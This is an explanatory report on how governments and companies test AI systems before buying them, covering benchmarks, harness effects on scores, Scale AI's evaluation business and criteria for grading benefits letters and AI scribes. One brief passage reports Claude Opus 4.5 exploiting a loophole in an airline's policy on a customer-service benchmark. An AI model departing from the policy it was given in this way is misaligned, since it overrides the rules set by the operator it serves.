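# Why governments and companies pay to have AI systems tested, and how they decide what good performance is

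## What it means to test an AI system before buying it

Before buying an AI system, companies and public bodies test whether it does the intended work well enough to justify the price. The buyer may run the test, pay a specialist firm to run it, or rely on results published by a vendor or research group. The tests often cover ordinary office work, such as answering customers' letters or pulling figures out of documents. Governments also test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and the same public bodies often do both kinds of testing with similar methods.

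### The parts of a test

Suppose a city's accounts office wants an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and work out when each payment is due. One test item might be an invoice dated 3 March 2026, with payment terms of 30 days, and the question "When is payment due?" An accountant has already worked out the correct answer, 2 April 2026, which is called the reference answer. A grader, which can be a person or a program, compares the system's output with the reference answer and scores the item 1 if the dates match and 0 if they don't.

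An evaluation is any organised test of how well an AI does something, with a stated way of scoring. An office buying a system to find the due dates on invoices would need to test it on many invoices, including awkward ones with missing dates or unusual terms. The metric is the quantity the test measures, which here could be the share of correct due dates or the cost per invoice. If the system gets 184 of 200 invoices right, its accuracy is 92%. The pass mark is the value the metric has to reach, so this system fails if the pass mark is 95%. The test is an acceptance test if the office will not accept the delivered system, or pay for it in full, until it has passed.

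A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, which lets people compare different systems. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: standardised datasets that represent a task or an ability, together with metrics for scoring performance on them. But not everyone uses the term this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, publishes guidance for outside testers. A footnote in its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that some people call a single test a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. Two vendors may therefore use the same word for different things in their offers to a buyer.

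The office would be wise to keep most of its 200 invoices private. If test items were in a model's training data, the model can score higher without being any better at the work. This is called contamination, and testers guard against it by using held-out data, which developers never see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, uses held-out data in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which it scheduled to start testing in summer 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on the data. An organisation can also contribute its own data to learn how leading models do on its task. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST cautions against expecting results on them to carry over to new data, and says that a result is not an endorsement.

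Held-out data also matters within the buyer's own team. Staff who adjust a system's instructions until its score goes up are fitting the system to those test items, so the score overstates how well the system performs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in testing. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustment and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the final run.

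### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained AI itself, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The buyer uses a system, which consists of the model, its instructions, the data and tools it can reach, and the people who check its work. Developers call the software around a model a harness or scaffold. The harness matters most for agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and model together.

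Tests on CORE-Bench showed how much the harness can matter. In this benchmark, an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its maintainers at Princeton had run every model in their own harness, CORE-Agent, to make the comparison fair. Their December 2025 report, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives the results for four Anthropic models that they ran instead in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

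| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

A buyer with only the CORE-Agent scores would have picked Opus 4.1. In Claude Code, it was the weakest of the four models and by far the most expensive. The Princeton results page for *Claude Code* lists its run at $331.79, compared with $87.16 for Opus 4.5. The maintainers were not sure why the order changed. They suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

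The cause is clearer in a more recent case. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features, for about $19,000. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so it can build on earlier work. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

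OpenAI had already argued about an earlier model that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings makes the comparison fair. Each argument is right for a different kind of buyer. A buyer that will use OpenAI's service with those features switched on cares about the higher score. A buyer that plans to use interchangeable models in its own software learns more from the standard setup, and would learn even more by testing the models in that software.

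Comparing scores from different test setups can mislead a buyer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, two months apart. The lower score comes from the standard harness, while the higher one is in line with the runs that used OpenAI's features. In the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but a purchasing memo that compared the two listed scores would overstate it.

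People are part of the system as well. On *Human in the Loop* (2025), a podcast from Scale, which sells AI evaluation to businesses, the engineer Felix Su gave the example of an agent that gets each step right 75% of the time. Its chance of getting two steps in a row right is about 56%. If an employee checks the first step and corrects any mistakes, the second step starts from correct work. Two offices could therefore buy the same model and software and get quite different results, depending on where their staff check the work.

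### What a test can decide at each stage of a purchase

Purchasing rules differ between countries and companies, but in a large purchase the buyer generally states what it needs, receives offers, compares them, awards a contract, takes delivery and then uses the product. A test can settle a different question at each step.

When the accounts office states its need, it has no AI system to test yet, but it can test its own understanding of the task by writing test items. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the AI should handle unusual cases. It proposes checking that two experts, working separately, reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. If two accountants disagree about the due date on an invoice with contradictory terms, the office has found a gap in its own rules that no vendor can fill. The office can also measure how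 often its current staff get the date right, which it needs to know to judge whether 92% accuracy is good.

In its invitation, the office can then tell vendors what it will measure and how, and include a few sample items while holding out the rest. Published benchmark scores are useful mainly for cutting a long list of candidates to a short one. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, NIST described benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but said that they cannot meet every objective. It asked procurement specialists, among others, for comments.

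A buyer comparing offers needs to test every vendor on the same items and grade them all the same way. It is less clear whether every vendor should also have to give its model the same instructions. Identical instructions keep conditions equal, but they may suit one model and hold back another, as CORE-Agent perhaps did with Opus 4.5. If the vendors are offering finished systems, it seems more sensible to let each set up its own and keep only the grading the same. The US government has begun to involve its testers around this stage. NIST reports that its AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation "at the stage of federal procurement".

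The office rarely awards a contract on a test score alone, because price, security and legal terms count too. At this point it can write the test into the contract, specifying the items, the grader, the number of runs and the pass mark. The vendor then has to deliver the score in its offer.

The office needs to test the winning system again on delivery, even if it did well in the comparison, because the delivered system may differ from the one the office tried. It now works with the office's real files and software. The model may also behave differently, because companies that host the same model can run it with different settings, for example storing its internal numbers less precisely to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the model's abilities can then differ materially. The office uses the result of this acceptance test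 to decide whether to accept the system and pay for it.

After that, the office has to monitor the system in use, because vendors update models, suppliers change the layout of their invoices, and staff find uses that nobody planned for. Rerunning the old test items shows whether the system still does what it did on delivery. Anthropic recommends expecting a pass rate of nearly 100% on such repeat tests, so that any drop stands out. Records from daily use reveal problems that the test items missed, but they don't include correct answers, so somebody has to work those out. The office can use these results to decide whether to demand a repair, restrict the system to simpler cases or decline to renew the contract.

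### Why ordinary software acceptance does not carry over

Buyers have long decided whether to accept ordinary software by checking its functions one at a time. For a given salary, for example, there is one correct amount of tax for a payroll program to deduct, and the program gives the same result every time. A tester can therefore run each check once and reject the program if a required function fails.

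AI systems break the first of these assumptions because their output varies between runs. This can happen even when a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, is set to zero, because the way a provider groups requests for processing can still change the answer. One successful run is therefore weak evidence, since a system that completes a task only 75% of the time will still probably pass a single demonstration.

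The buyer also has to decide whether the system must succeed on every run or only on at least one of several. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* runs succeed with probability *p*^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For three runs with *p* at 0.75, Anthropic gives the first probability as about 42%, and the second is about 98%. The 98% figure is the relevant one for drafting a slogan, where a person picks the best of three attempts. If the system tells citizens what benefits they are entitled to, the 42% figure is more relevant because the system needs to be right every time.

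The other assumption, that there is one right output, fails even on simple tasks. "April 2, 2026" and "2 April 2026" are equally correct, but a program that checks for an exact match accepts only one of them. On CORE-Bench, automatic grading rejected "96.12" because the expected value was "96.124991…". When the maintainers reviewed Opus 4.5's failures by hand, they accepted its answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth task that could no longer be reproduced, which raised its score from 78% to 95%. Many of these faults appeared only when an agent could reach a right answer in a way the designers had not foreseen, so they went unnoticed while the best agents solved only about a fifth of the tasks.

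Longer outputs, such as a letter or a report, have no single reference answer, so graders use a rubric, a written scale that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each score. The graders may be experts or another AI model. If a model does the grading, someone has to check a sample of its grades against human ones. Sometimes people disagree about what the system should be trying to achieve. On a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, Opus 4.5 failed a booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Anthropic presents this as a case of a model being too capable for its test, but an airline buying the system might well agree with the failing grade.

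Some habits from ordinary software still apply. Su argued on Scale's podcast that the engineering hasn't changed, and that teams should still keep versions of their tests, set a bar the system must clear before release, and turn every failure in use into a new test. But the buyer now decides yes or no at the end, by comparing a measured rate with a pass mark, and the result depends on earlier choices about items, graders and runs that ordinary software seldom required. Those choices take expert time, which raises the question of what buyers gain by paying for such tests. Buyers must also decide what good performance means for their own task, and how much they can learn from standard benchmarks that other people built for other purposes.

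## Why testing makes up so much of what some AI vendors sell

In October 2025, Jason Droege, then interim chief executive of Scale AI, said that for company and government customers "it's mostly evals", or tests. Scale started in 2016 by labelling data for self-driving cars, grew by selling training data to AI labs, and now also builds AI applications for companies and governments. Droege's claim was narrower than it may sound, and did not mean that those customers spend most of their money with Scale on testing.

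### What Droege was talking about

The remark comes from a Lenny's Podcast interview, *Scale AI CEO on Meta's $14B deal* (2025). The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked how much of what Scale and its experts provide is evals "versus other types of data". Droege answered that a lot of it is, and that for companies and governments most of it is, because somebody has to establish "what good looks like". He was describing the material that experts produce, not Scale's revenue, and he gave no figures. His claim could be true even if a customer spent most of its budget on software and engineers, as long as the experts on the project spent most of their hours on test cases.

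Even if the claim is only about expert work, it depends on what counts as an eval. Earlier in the interview, Droege described a tool that Scale built for a healthcare system whose doctors see patients with rare conditions. The tool reads each patient's 200 to 300 pages of records and picks out the five to ten points the doctor most needs to consider. In one case it found an allergy that would have conflicted with the medication the patient was about to receive. Droege said off-the-shelf models worked only up to a point, after which the healthcare system's own people had to do "their own labeling". When Rachitsky asked whether evals in this example meant a doctor reading the records and noting what the tool should find, Droege agreed that this was a very big part of it, so he seems to have called the same work both labeling and evals.

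A doctor's list of important points is training data if engineers use it to adjust the model, and a reference answer if they hold it back and compare the tool's output with it. The doctor does the same job either way, so even someone with Scale's timesheets would struggle to check whether the work was "mostly evals".

### What the customer receives

In February 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired Scale for one year to work out how the military should test large language models. One intended use of the models was organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units record what went well or badly in an operation.

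According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating* (2024), Scale and people from the Defense Department planned to write prompts and good responses to them. Several layers of reviewers would then check that each response was as good as one from a competent human in the military, because a language model can give five accurate answers to one question, and small differences in wording can change what they mean. Scale would hold back the finished sets, run existing models on them, and write a model card for each model, a short document on what the model is suited to and how well it performs. The office wanted to automate as much of this as possible so that it could rerun the tests on each new model and see early on where it would probably fail. Eventually, it wanted models to alert officials when their use strayed outside the subjects the tests had covered.

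Scale AI said in its own announcement that it would build the tests into its testing platform. The customer would therefore get test cases, expert judgements and documents, and also a reason to keep using Scale AI's software.

By November 2026, Scale was describing a similar package for government agencies in general. Mohamed, who works in Scale's public-sector business, writes in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* that the test set should include typical, difficult and unusual cases. Before anyone tunes the system, the vendor and the agency agree on a scoring guide with explicit criteria such as accuracy, format, completeness and tone. A full run should take less than ten minutes, so engineers can repeat it after every change. People can't grade a few hundred long answers that quickly, so a program or another AI model has to do most of the grading. Mohamed says that repeatedly changing the instructions,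 while keeping the same model, typically raises a system's score on such a set from around 70% to the high 80s or low 90s.

Expert time is the expensive part of testing. Droege said that about 80% of the people in Scale's expert network have at least a bachelor's degree and about 15% have a PhD. Eighteen months earlier, a typical task had been choosing the better of two short stories, but tasks now took hours. If two doctors each spent an hour on each of 300 patient records at $150 an hour, for example, the reference answers would cost $90,000, not including the cost of writing software or running a model.

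### What the revenue and contract figures show

Scale had just under $1 billion of revenue in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). The company has a data business, which mainly serves AI labs, and an applications business, which serves companies and governments. In September 2025, Scale's Jason Droege said that applications brought in $200–300 million and that the data business was "very, very large" (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025). In July 2026, Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale expected applications to overtake data within 18 months. In December, Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026) reported that the company was cutting jobs in the team that serves AI labs as it reorganised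 around companies and governments.

Evaluation is part of both businesses. In its review of 2025, Scale AI (2026) counted its evaluation lab as part of the data business. The lab published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models that year. Tests for a hospital or a ministry belong to applications. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, describes Scale's evaluation product as part of the workflows of Scale's three core products. A customer may therefore get testing as a feature of something else it has bought, and Scale's review doesn't report revenue from testing separately.

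Still, tests are unlikely to have brought in most of the applications revenue, though Droege's remark could be read that way. If they had, Scale would have earned at least $100 million a year from them. At $90,000 for a set of reference answers, that is more than 1,100 sets a year, or more than 200 if Scale charged five times as much. Mohamed says his framework draws on "dozens" of deployments in various countries. The estimate is crude, since one deployment can need several test sets and military work may cost far more, but the gap between the number of sets and the number of deployments is large.

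Scale's defence awards are easier to examine because the government publishes some of the details. But the headline figure is usually the most that agencies may order, and they can order much less.

| Award | Ceiling | Known orders | Place of testing in the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-and-evaluation purchase agreement, January 2022 | $249 million | $0 by April 2025 | The whole purpose |
| Testing framework for language models, February 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | The whole purpose |
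| Army research contract, August 2025 | $99.5 million | $2.3 million by September 2025 | One item in a list |
| Pentagon-wide agreement, September 2025 | $100 million, raised to $500 million in May 2026 | $40.7 million for the first project | A function of the platforms on offer |

The agreement devoted entirely to testing had produced no orders after more than three years, according to HigherGov, a database of US government contracts. The Pentagon may still have bought testing from Scale, since the 2024 project went ahead, presumably under another contract. The $249 million is a ceiling that may also cover other vendors, so it doesn't show how much Scale earned from evaluation.

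The Army contract is broader and includes data labelling, dataset creation, model development, testing, software platforms and engineering support, according to Scale AI (2025). HigherGov's figure of $2.3 million in orders dates from three weeks after the award, so the total has probably grown since.

The largest agreement lets any part of the Pentagon buy Scale's products without a new competition. Its first project was for AI-ready data (Axios, *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*, 2025). When the agreement's ceiling rose to $500 million, Harris's *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (2026) listed what departments could buy: a system for labelling data and building computer-vision models, a platform to adapt, test and run generative AI, a decision-support tool for officers and analysts, and short engineering projects. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins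 $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) described the purpose as sifting data and helping with decisions. Scale says demand had exceeded the original ceiling (Washington Technology, *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M*, 2026). This is good evidence of demand for Scale's products as a whole, but very little of it concerns testing.

Sales at Arena, formerly LMArena, are the clearest sign that customers will pay for testing on its own. The company runs a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It began selling evaluations in September 2025 and said that by December customers were using them at a rate of about $30 million a year. That is only about 3% of Scale's revenue, and Arena's customers include the AI labs themselves. Mercor is much bigger, with a yearly revenue rate of about $500 million in autumn 2025, but like Scale it hires professionals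 to produce both training data and tests, mostly for AI labs. Vals AI tests models on legal and financial work, which is closer to what an ordinary company buyer needs.

### The economic case for paying for a test

Buyers could badly need testing, whatever its share of revenue. The argument for this has five steps. A buyer can't judge an AI system by looking at it, the seller knows more about it than the buyer does, and a contract can't list everything the system should do. A set of test cases can therefore serve as the specification, the developers' target and proof of delivery. The test also keeps its value when the next model replaces the current one. Each step is partly right but faces a serious objection.

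Inspection can miss serious mistakes when they are rare. Suppose a system that drafts letters to citizens makes a serious mistake in one letter in 200. A manager who reads 50 letters has a 78% chance of seeing no serious mistakes, yet an office that sends 10,000 letters a year will send about 50 that contain one. Droege told Axios in May 2026 that customers gave a similar reason for not adopting AI products: the products usually worked beautifully but could also make huge mistakes. In the podcast interview, he said that pilot projects get 60% or 70% of the way and people then assume the rest will be easy. He compared it to keeping a data centre running, where each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times the investment.

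But buyers can judge many AI products simply by using them. A programmer finds out within days whether a coding assistant helps, and can cancel the subscription if it doesn't. *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, an episode of the same podcast, Lenny's Newsletter, discusses "no evals" claims about Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers who use their own product all day learn much of what they would learn from a formal test. Mohamed likewise recommends off-the-shelf products for translation, internal drafting and questions about public documents.

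The need for a formal test also depends on how well the current process works. Droege gave the example of a human process that is right only 10% or 20% of the time, where a system that reaches 50% to 80% is plainly an improvement. If staff are already right 98% of the time, a manager can't tell by eye whether a system is slightly better or slightly worse. The case for a formal test is strongest when the current process is already that accurate, or when a single mistake is expensive.

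"The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, explains how a market can be ruined when sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof's example was used cars, but the reasoning also applies to invoice software. Suppose half of the systems on sale are good and half are bad. A good one is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $80,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Suppliers of good systems would lose money at that price, so they leave. Buyers then expect only bad systems and offer no more than $20,000. Nobody sells a good system, although each sale would have created $20,000 of value. A reliable test that costs less than $20,000 would make the sale possible, and the supplier of a good system might even pay for it, because a bad system couldn't pass.

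Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can also reduce buyers' uncertainty about quality. An AI vendor could promise refunds, or charge only for invoices that it processes correctly. This is an alternative to testing before the purchase, but somebody still has to decide which invoices the system got right, so the two sides need reference answers and a grader for the live work.

A more awkward objection is that the seller may not know much either. Emily Xue, Scale's head of enterprise AI, previously worked on Google's Gemini models. She told the podcast Software Engineering Daily that the developers had very limited exposure to what companies need, and that labs had no criteria for evaluating professional work inside a company. Customers also disagree with one another. A large academic hospital and a community clinic, for example, may have quite different standards for an AI service.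 Droege similarly said that the same words in a document can matter more in one company than in another.

Xue and Droege both spoke for a firm that sells the remedy, but their account is plausible. A vendor knows how it trained its model, but may not know how the model will handle one city's invoices. In that case Akerlof's model fits poorly, because the test produces information that neither side had before. The buyer still has reason to pay for the test, but can't buy a finished one from outside, because its own staff have much of the necessary knowledge.

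Contracts for AI, like those for other purchases, can't specify in advance what each party should do in every situation. Economists such as Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied what happens as a result. A contract for an AI system that processes invoices can require correct due dates, but it probably won't mention a supplier who crosses out the printed terms and writes new ones by hand, or a credit note that looks like an invoice. Test cases help because an accountant can give the right answers for fifty awkward invoices more easily than she can write a rule that covers them all.

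Yet a list of fifty examples is also incomplete. A vendor whose payment depends on those examples has an incentive to get them right and neglect everything else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem among employees in 1991. If an employer rewards only the duties that are easy to measure, employees neglect the others. Adding test cases reduces the problem but never removes it.

Research on incomplete contracts suggests a different remedy. Grossman, Hart and Moore argued that when a contract has gaps, it matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. For an AI buyer, that means the right to add test cases when something unexpected turns up and the ability to run the test without the vendor's help. Mohamed's advice is similar. He divides a tailored system into eight parts and says the agency should own or control seven of them, including the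 test set, and license only the model. But if the tests run only on the vendor's platform, a buyer that owns the cases is less independent than it appears.

The idea that a test can be a specification is popular among software developers. They traditionally begin with a product requirements document, which describes what a product should do. The *Hottest new skill* episode calls evals a new version of that document that also tests the product continuously. Another Lenny's Newsletter episode, about the evaluation company Braintrust, presents the same idea from the developer's side, with people writing down what good performance is and leaving the model to work out how to achieve it. The vendor can then adjust the system until its score rises, and the buyer can use the final score to decide whether to pay.

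One set of cases can't do all of this well. Mohamed wants every change scored against the same set, which is sensible for development. But tuning a system to a test inflates its score on that test, so the final score is weak proof of delivery unless the buyer has also held out some cases for deciding whether to accept the system.

A system can also pass every test and still be a bad purchase, because test scores don't show whether people will use it or what results it will bring. Mohamed notes that an unused system "costs 100% and returns zero". He would measure adoption first, then what changed after the system arrived, then results for citizens and the financial return. In its research on large companies, Scale counted a project as successful only if it went from pilot to production and people used it as a meaningful part of their work. On the *Software Engineering Daily* podcast, the host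 and Xue discussed Scale's finding that about 6% of the companies were succeeding.

Mohamed says models are swapped every few months. With its own invoice test, the accounts office can check each new model and switch when a cheaper one does just as well. Without a test, it has to rely on the vendor's word or start its assessment again. In 2024, the Pentagon planned to rerun its tests on new models for the same reason.

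But tests also become less reliable over time, because tax rules change and better models expose faults in the grading, as happened with CORE-Bench. Mohamed himself calls the agency's structured knowledge of its own field the most durable asset. If a test does outlast several models, that weakens the case that testing is a large and lasting business, because the expensive expert work happens mainly once and an automated rerun costs little. Vendors can expect steady evaluation revenue only if customers keep adding new tasks or the old tests need constant repair.

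### Other explanations for the sales

A careful buyer might want a test for economic reasons, but those may not be the reasons vendors sell so much testing. There are at least three less flattering explanations.

One reason is that evaluation can lead to larger sales. In Mohamed's account, a project starts by defining the use and building the test set. The vendor then measures a first version and improves it before the agency reaches a decision point, which is followed by deployment and maintenance. By then, the vendor knows the agency's data and staff better than any competitor does. Semafor's *Scale AI CEO* (2026) reports that Scale sends employees into companies to learn what they need and then build systems for them. Droege guessed at the same event that only 3,000 to 5,000 people in the world can do such work on critical processes. With people that scarce, a vendor is unlikely to want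 them only to write tests.

If this explanation is right, evaluation should bring in little money compared with the work that follows, and vendors should tend to bundle it with other products. Both fit what is known about Scale. The order of its Pentagon contracts supports the explanation less well. The 2024 testing project came before the agreement that has now reached $500 million, but Scale had been labelling data for the Pentagon since 2020, so testing wasn't how it first won work there. Arena's sales also show that some customers buy evaluation from a firm that isn't trying to build their applications. Even so, for a company with Scale's mix of products, testing's role as an opening sale seems to best explain why it features so heavily in the pitch.

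Vendors may also be using "evaluation" as a new name for work they already did. The healthcare example supports this, since Droege called the doctors' work labelling at one point and accepted the term "evals" at another. Scale also has a motive for renaming the work. Axios reported that Droege wanted to signal that the company was more than a data annotation business, and "evals" sounds more advanced than "labelling".

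There is less support for the stronger charge that vendors pass off ordinary integration work, such as connecting a system to old databases and staff logins, as evaluation. Mohamed lists integration separately and says it is typically the largest cost and the one buyers underestimate most. This counts against the charge and makes it harder to believe that customers spend most of their money on evals. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for an itemised quote that states how many test cases they will receive and who will write and own them.

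Buyers may also want legal cover: a document to show a court, an auditor or a journalist if the system causes harm. Droege named legal, policy and regulatory approval among the reasons why automating an important process takes 6 to 12 months. Mohamed promotes the test set partly for governance, because a regulator can rerun it independently. These are respectable reasons to pay for testing, but an organisation that mainly wants cover will be content with one favourable report before launch, preferably signed by a well-known firm. It may even avoid testing difficult cases, since a recorded failure could help the other side in a lawsuit.

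The Pentagon's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation well, because a department that wanted cover would presumably have protected its own testers, and it cut its operational testing office in half. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that the cut signalled faster adoption of AI without the rigorous processes that had existed since the 1980s. Her criticism also counts against the idea that governments want a lot of testing of any kind. For companies, orders placed after launch would be the best clue to their motives, because a company that wants a working system has to pay for new tests whenever the model or its own work changes, while one that only wants a document on file can stop after the first report.

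## How a buyer defines good performance

A benefits agency that wants an AI system to sort incoming letters and draft replies needs written criteria for testing it. The criteria should be specific enough that two graders reading the same reply usually reach the same verdict. Asking vendors for "accurate and helpful answers" would not be enough, because different people would apply that requirement differently.

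### From the work to a list of errors

The agency begins by describing the work. Sorting means putting each letter in a category, such as a change of circumstances, an appeal or a request for urgent help, and most letters have one right category. Answering is harder to test because many replies can be right. The description should also state which letters the system must leave alone, and whether a caseworker approves each reply before it goes out, because a mistake that a caseworker could fix in a few minutes could cost someone a month's rent if the letter is posted.

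The agency then needs a sample of real letters, with names and other personal details removed. It might draw 300 at random from a year's post and have staff pick another 100 that are rare or difficult, such as a letter that mentions an eviction only in its last line. It should report results for the two groups separately. If the system handles 95% of the random letters and 70% of the difficult ones correctly, the combined figure is about 89%, which is wrong for both groups. Sam Denton, head of enterprise machine learning at Scale, said his team asks a customer for a limited set of human-written examples and then generates more by machine. This is cheap, but generated letters may well be tidier than the ones people send.

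Health services face the same choices when they buy AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinician's note. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) had 16 specialists see actors playing patients while two AI scribes recorded every visit. Some visits included an interpreter or noisy interruptions. The specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50, lower than the scores reported from ordinary clinics. Brunner and colleagues intended the study as a stress test, so its result is better for finding weaknesses than for predicting everyday quality.

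The Canadian province of Ontario tested scribes on much less material. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. A scribe that gets a drug wrong in one visit in ten has an 81% chance of making no such mistake in two recordings. Even so, the checkers found errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

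These errors barely affected the outcome, because the accuracy of the notes was worth only 20 of the 530 points available, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Bidders needed 371 points but had no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. Supply Ontario told the Auditor General of Ontario that the overall weighting was appropriate, though it agreed to set minimum scores in future. The summary of requirements in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* sets a 30-second limit for transcription but asks only for "detailed, high-quality notes". A buyer can end up setting stricter requirements for things that are easy to put a number on, such as speed, than for things that matter more.

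Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit judged scribes from 2024, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He is right that the error counts are a poor guide to today's products, but his objections don't explain why the buyer gave accuracy so little weight when the products on offer were making such mistakes. Participants in a discussion reported by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also noted that the tools were changing quickly, and concluded that public bodies need to evaluate them regularly.

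The benefits agency can avoid Ontario's problem by ranking errors by the harm they do before it assigns any points. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes two answers from tests of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for its published guidance. Asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot replied that it would not, although it can be. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, it answered "No", which is right only if the person's total income stays within £35,000. The first answer is false and the second leaves out a condition at the point where the reader needs it, but either could leave someone with an unexpected bill, so both should rank well above a clumsy sentence.

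### Criteria for the benefits letters

The agency can now turn its list of errors into criteria. It first has to decide what to measure, and then it will need a pass mark for most of the criteria.

| Criterion | What graders check | What the agency measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The letter's category, and each statement in the reply against the agency's rules | Share of letters in the right category; share of replies with no false statement |
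| Omissions | Whether the reply contains every fact the person needs in order to act, such as a deadline or a right of appeal | Share of replies that lack an essential fact |
| Tone | Whether the reply is plain and polite, and avoids blame and promises the agency can't keep | Average score from a panel of claimants |
| Referral to a person | Whether a caseworker receives every letter about homelessness, self-harm or a disputed decision | Share of these letters referred; share of other letters referred needlessly |
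| Equal treatment | Whether people with the same facts get the same substance, whatever their name or command of English | Differences in error rates between groups |
| Cost | All spending on the reply, including staff time | Cost per correctly answered letter |

Omissions need a separate score because graders can like a text that leaves something out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian test of six scribes, rated the notes good to excellent but found persistent omissions. Referral needs two measures, urgent letters missed and work saved, because a system that refers every letter to a caseworker would never miss an urgent one but would save no work.

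To check for equal treatment, the agency can write the same letter in fluent and broken English, or under different names, and compare the replies. It also needs enough real letters from each group to compare error rates. An overall average can hide a difference between groups. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults, but worse for children. Ontario asked bidders to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results.

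The vendor's price may be a small part of the cost. Suppose a caseworker who costs $40 an hour takes 15 minutes to write a reply, or $10. The system charges $0.50 a reply, checking a draft takes six minutes ($4), and one draft in five needs a complete rewrite, which adds $2 on average. The reply then costs $6.50, so the agency saves $3.50, compared with $9.50 if the vendor's price were the only cost. In the emergency-medicine comparison, doctors spent more time in the notes section of the patient record with the AI scribe than with a human one.

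### Reference answers and the meaning of "accurate"

For each letter in the sample, an experienced caseworker writes a reference answer or a list of what a good reply must contain. Suppose a claimant writes, "I started a part-time job on 1 May. Will my benefit stop?" Under the agency's rules, the answer has five facts: her payment will fall but not stop, she must report her earnings, she has 14 days to do so, she should enclose a payslip, and she will have to repay any overpayment. A reply that states four of these correctly and adds nothing false has a factual precision of 100%, because all its statements are true. Its factual recall, the share of the required facts it contains, is 80%.

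*GOV.UK Chat*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of the chatbot, lists both metrics. But the score would be 80% whether the reply left out the payslip or the 14-day deadline, and missing the deadline could cost the claimant money. The caseworker should therefore mark some facts as essential, so that a reply fails if it lacks any of them.

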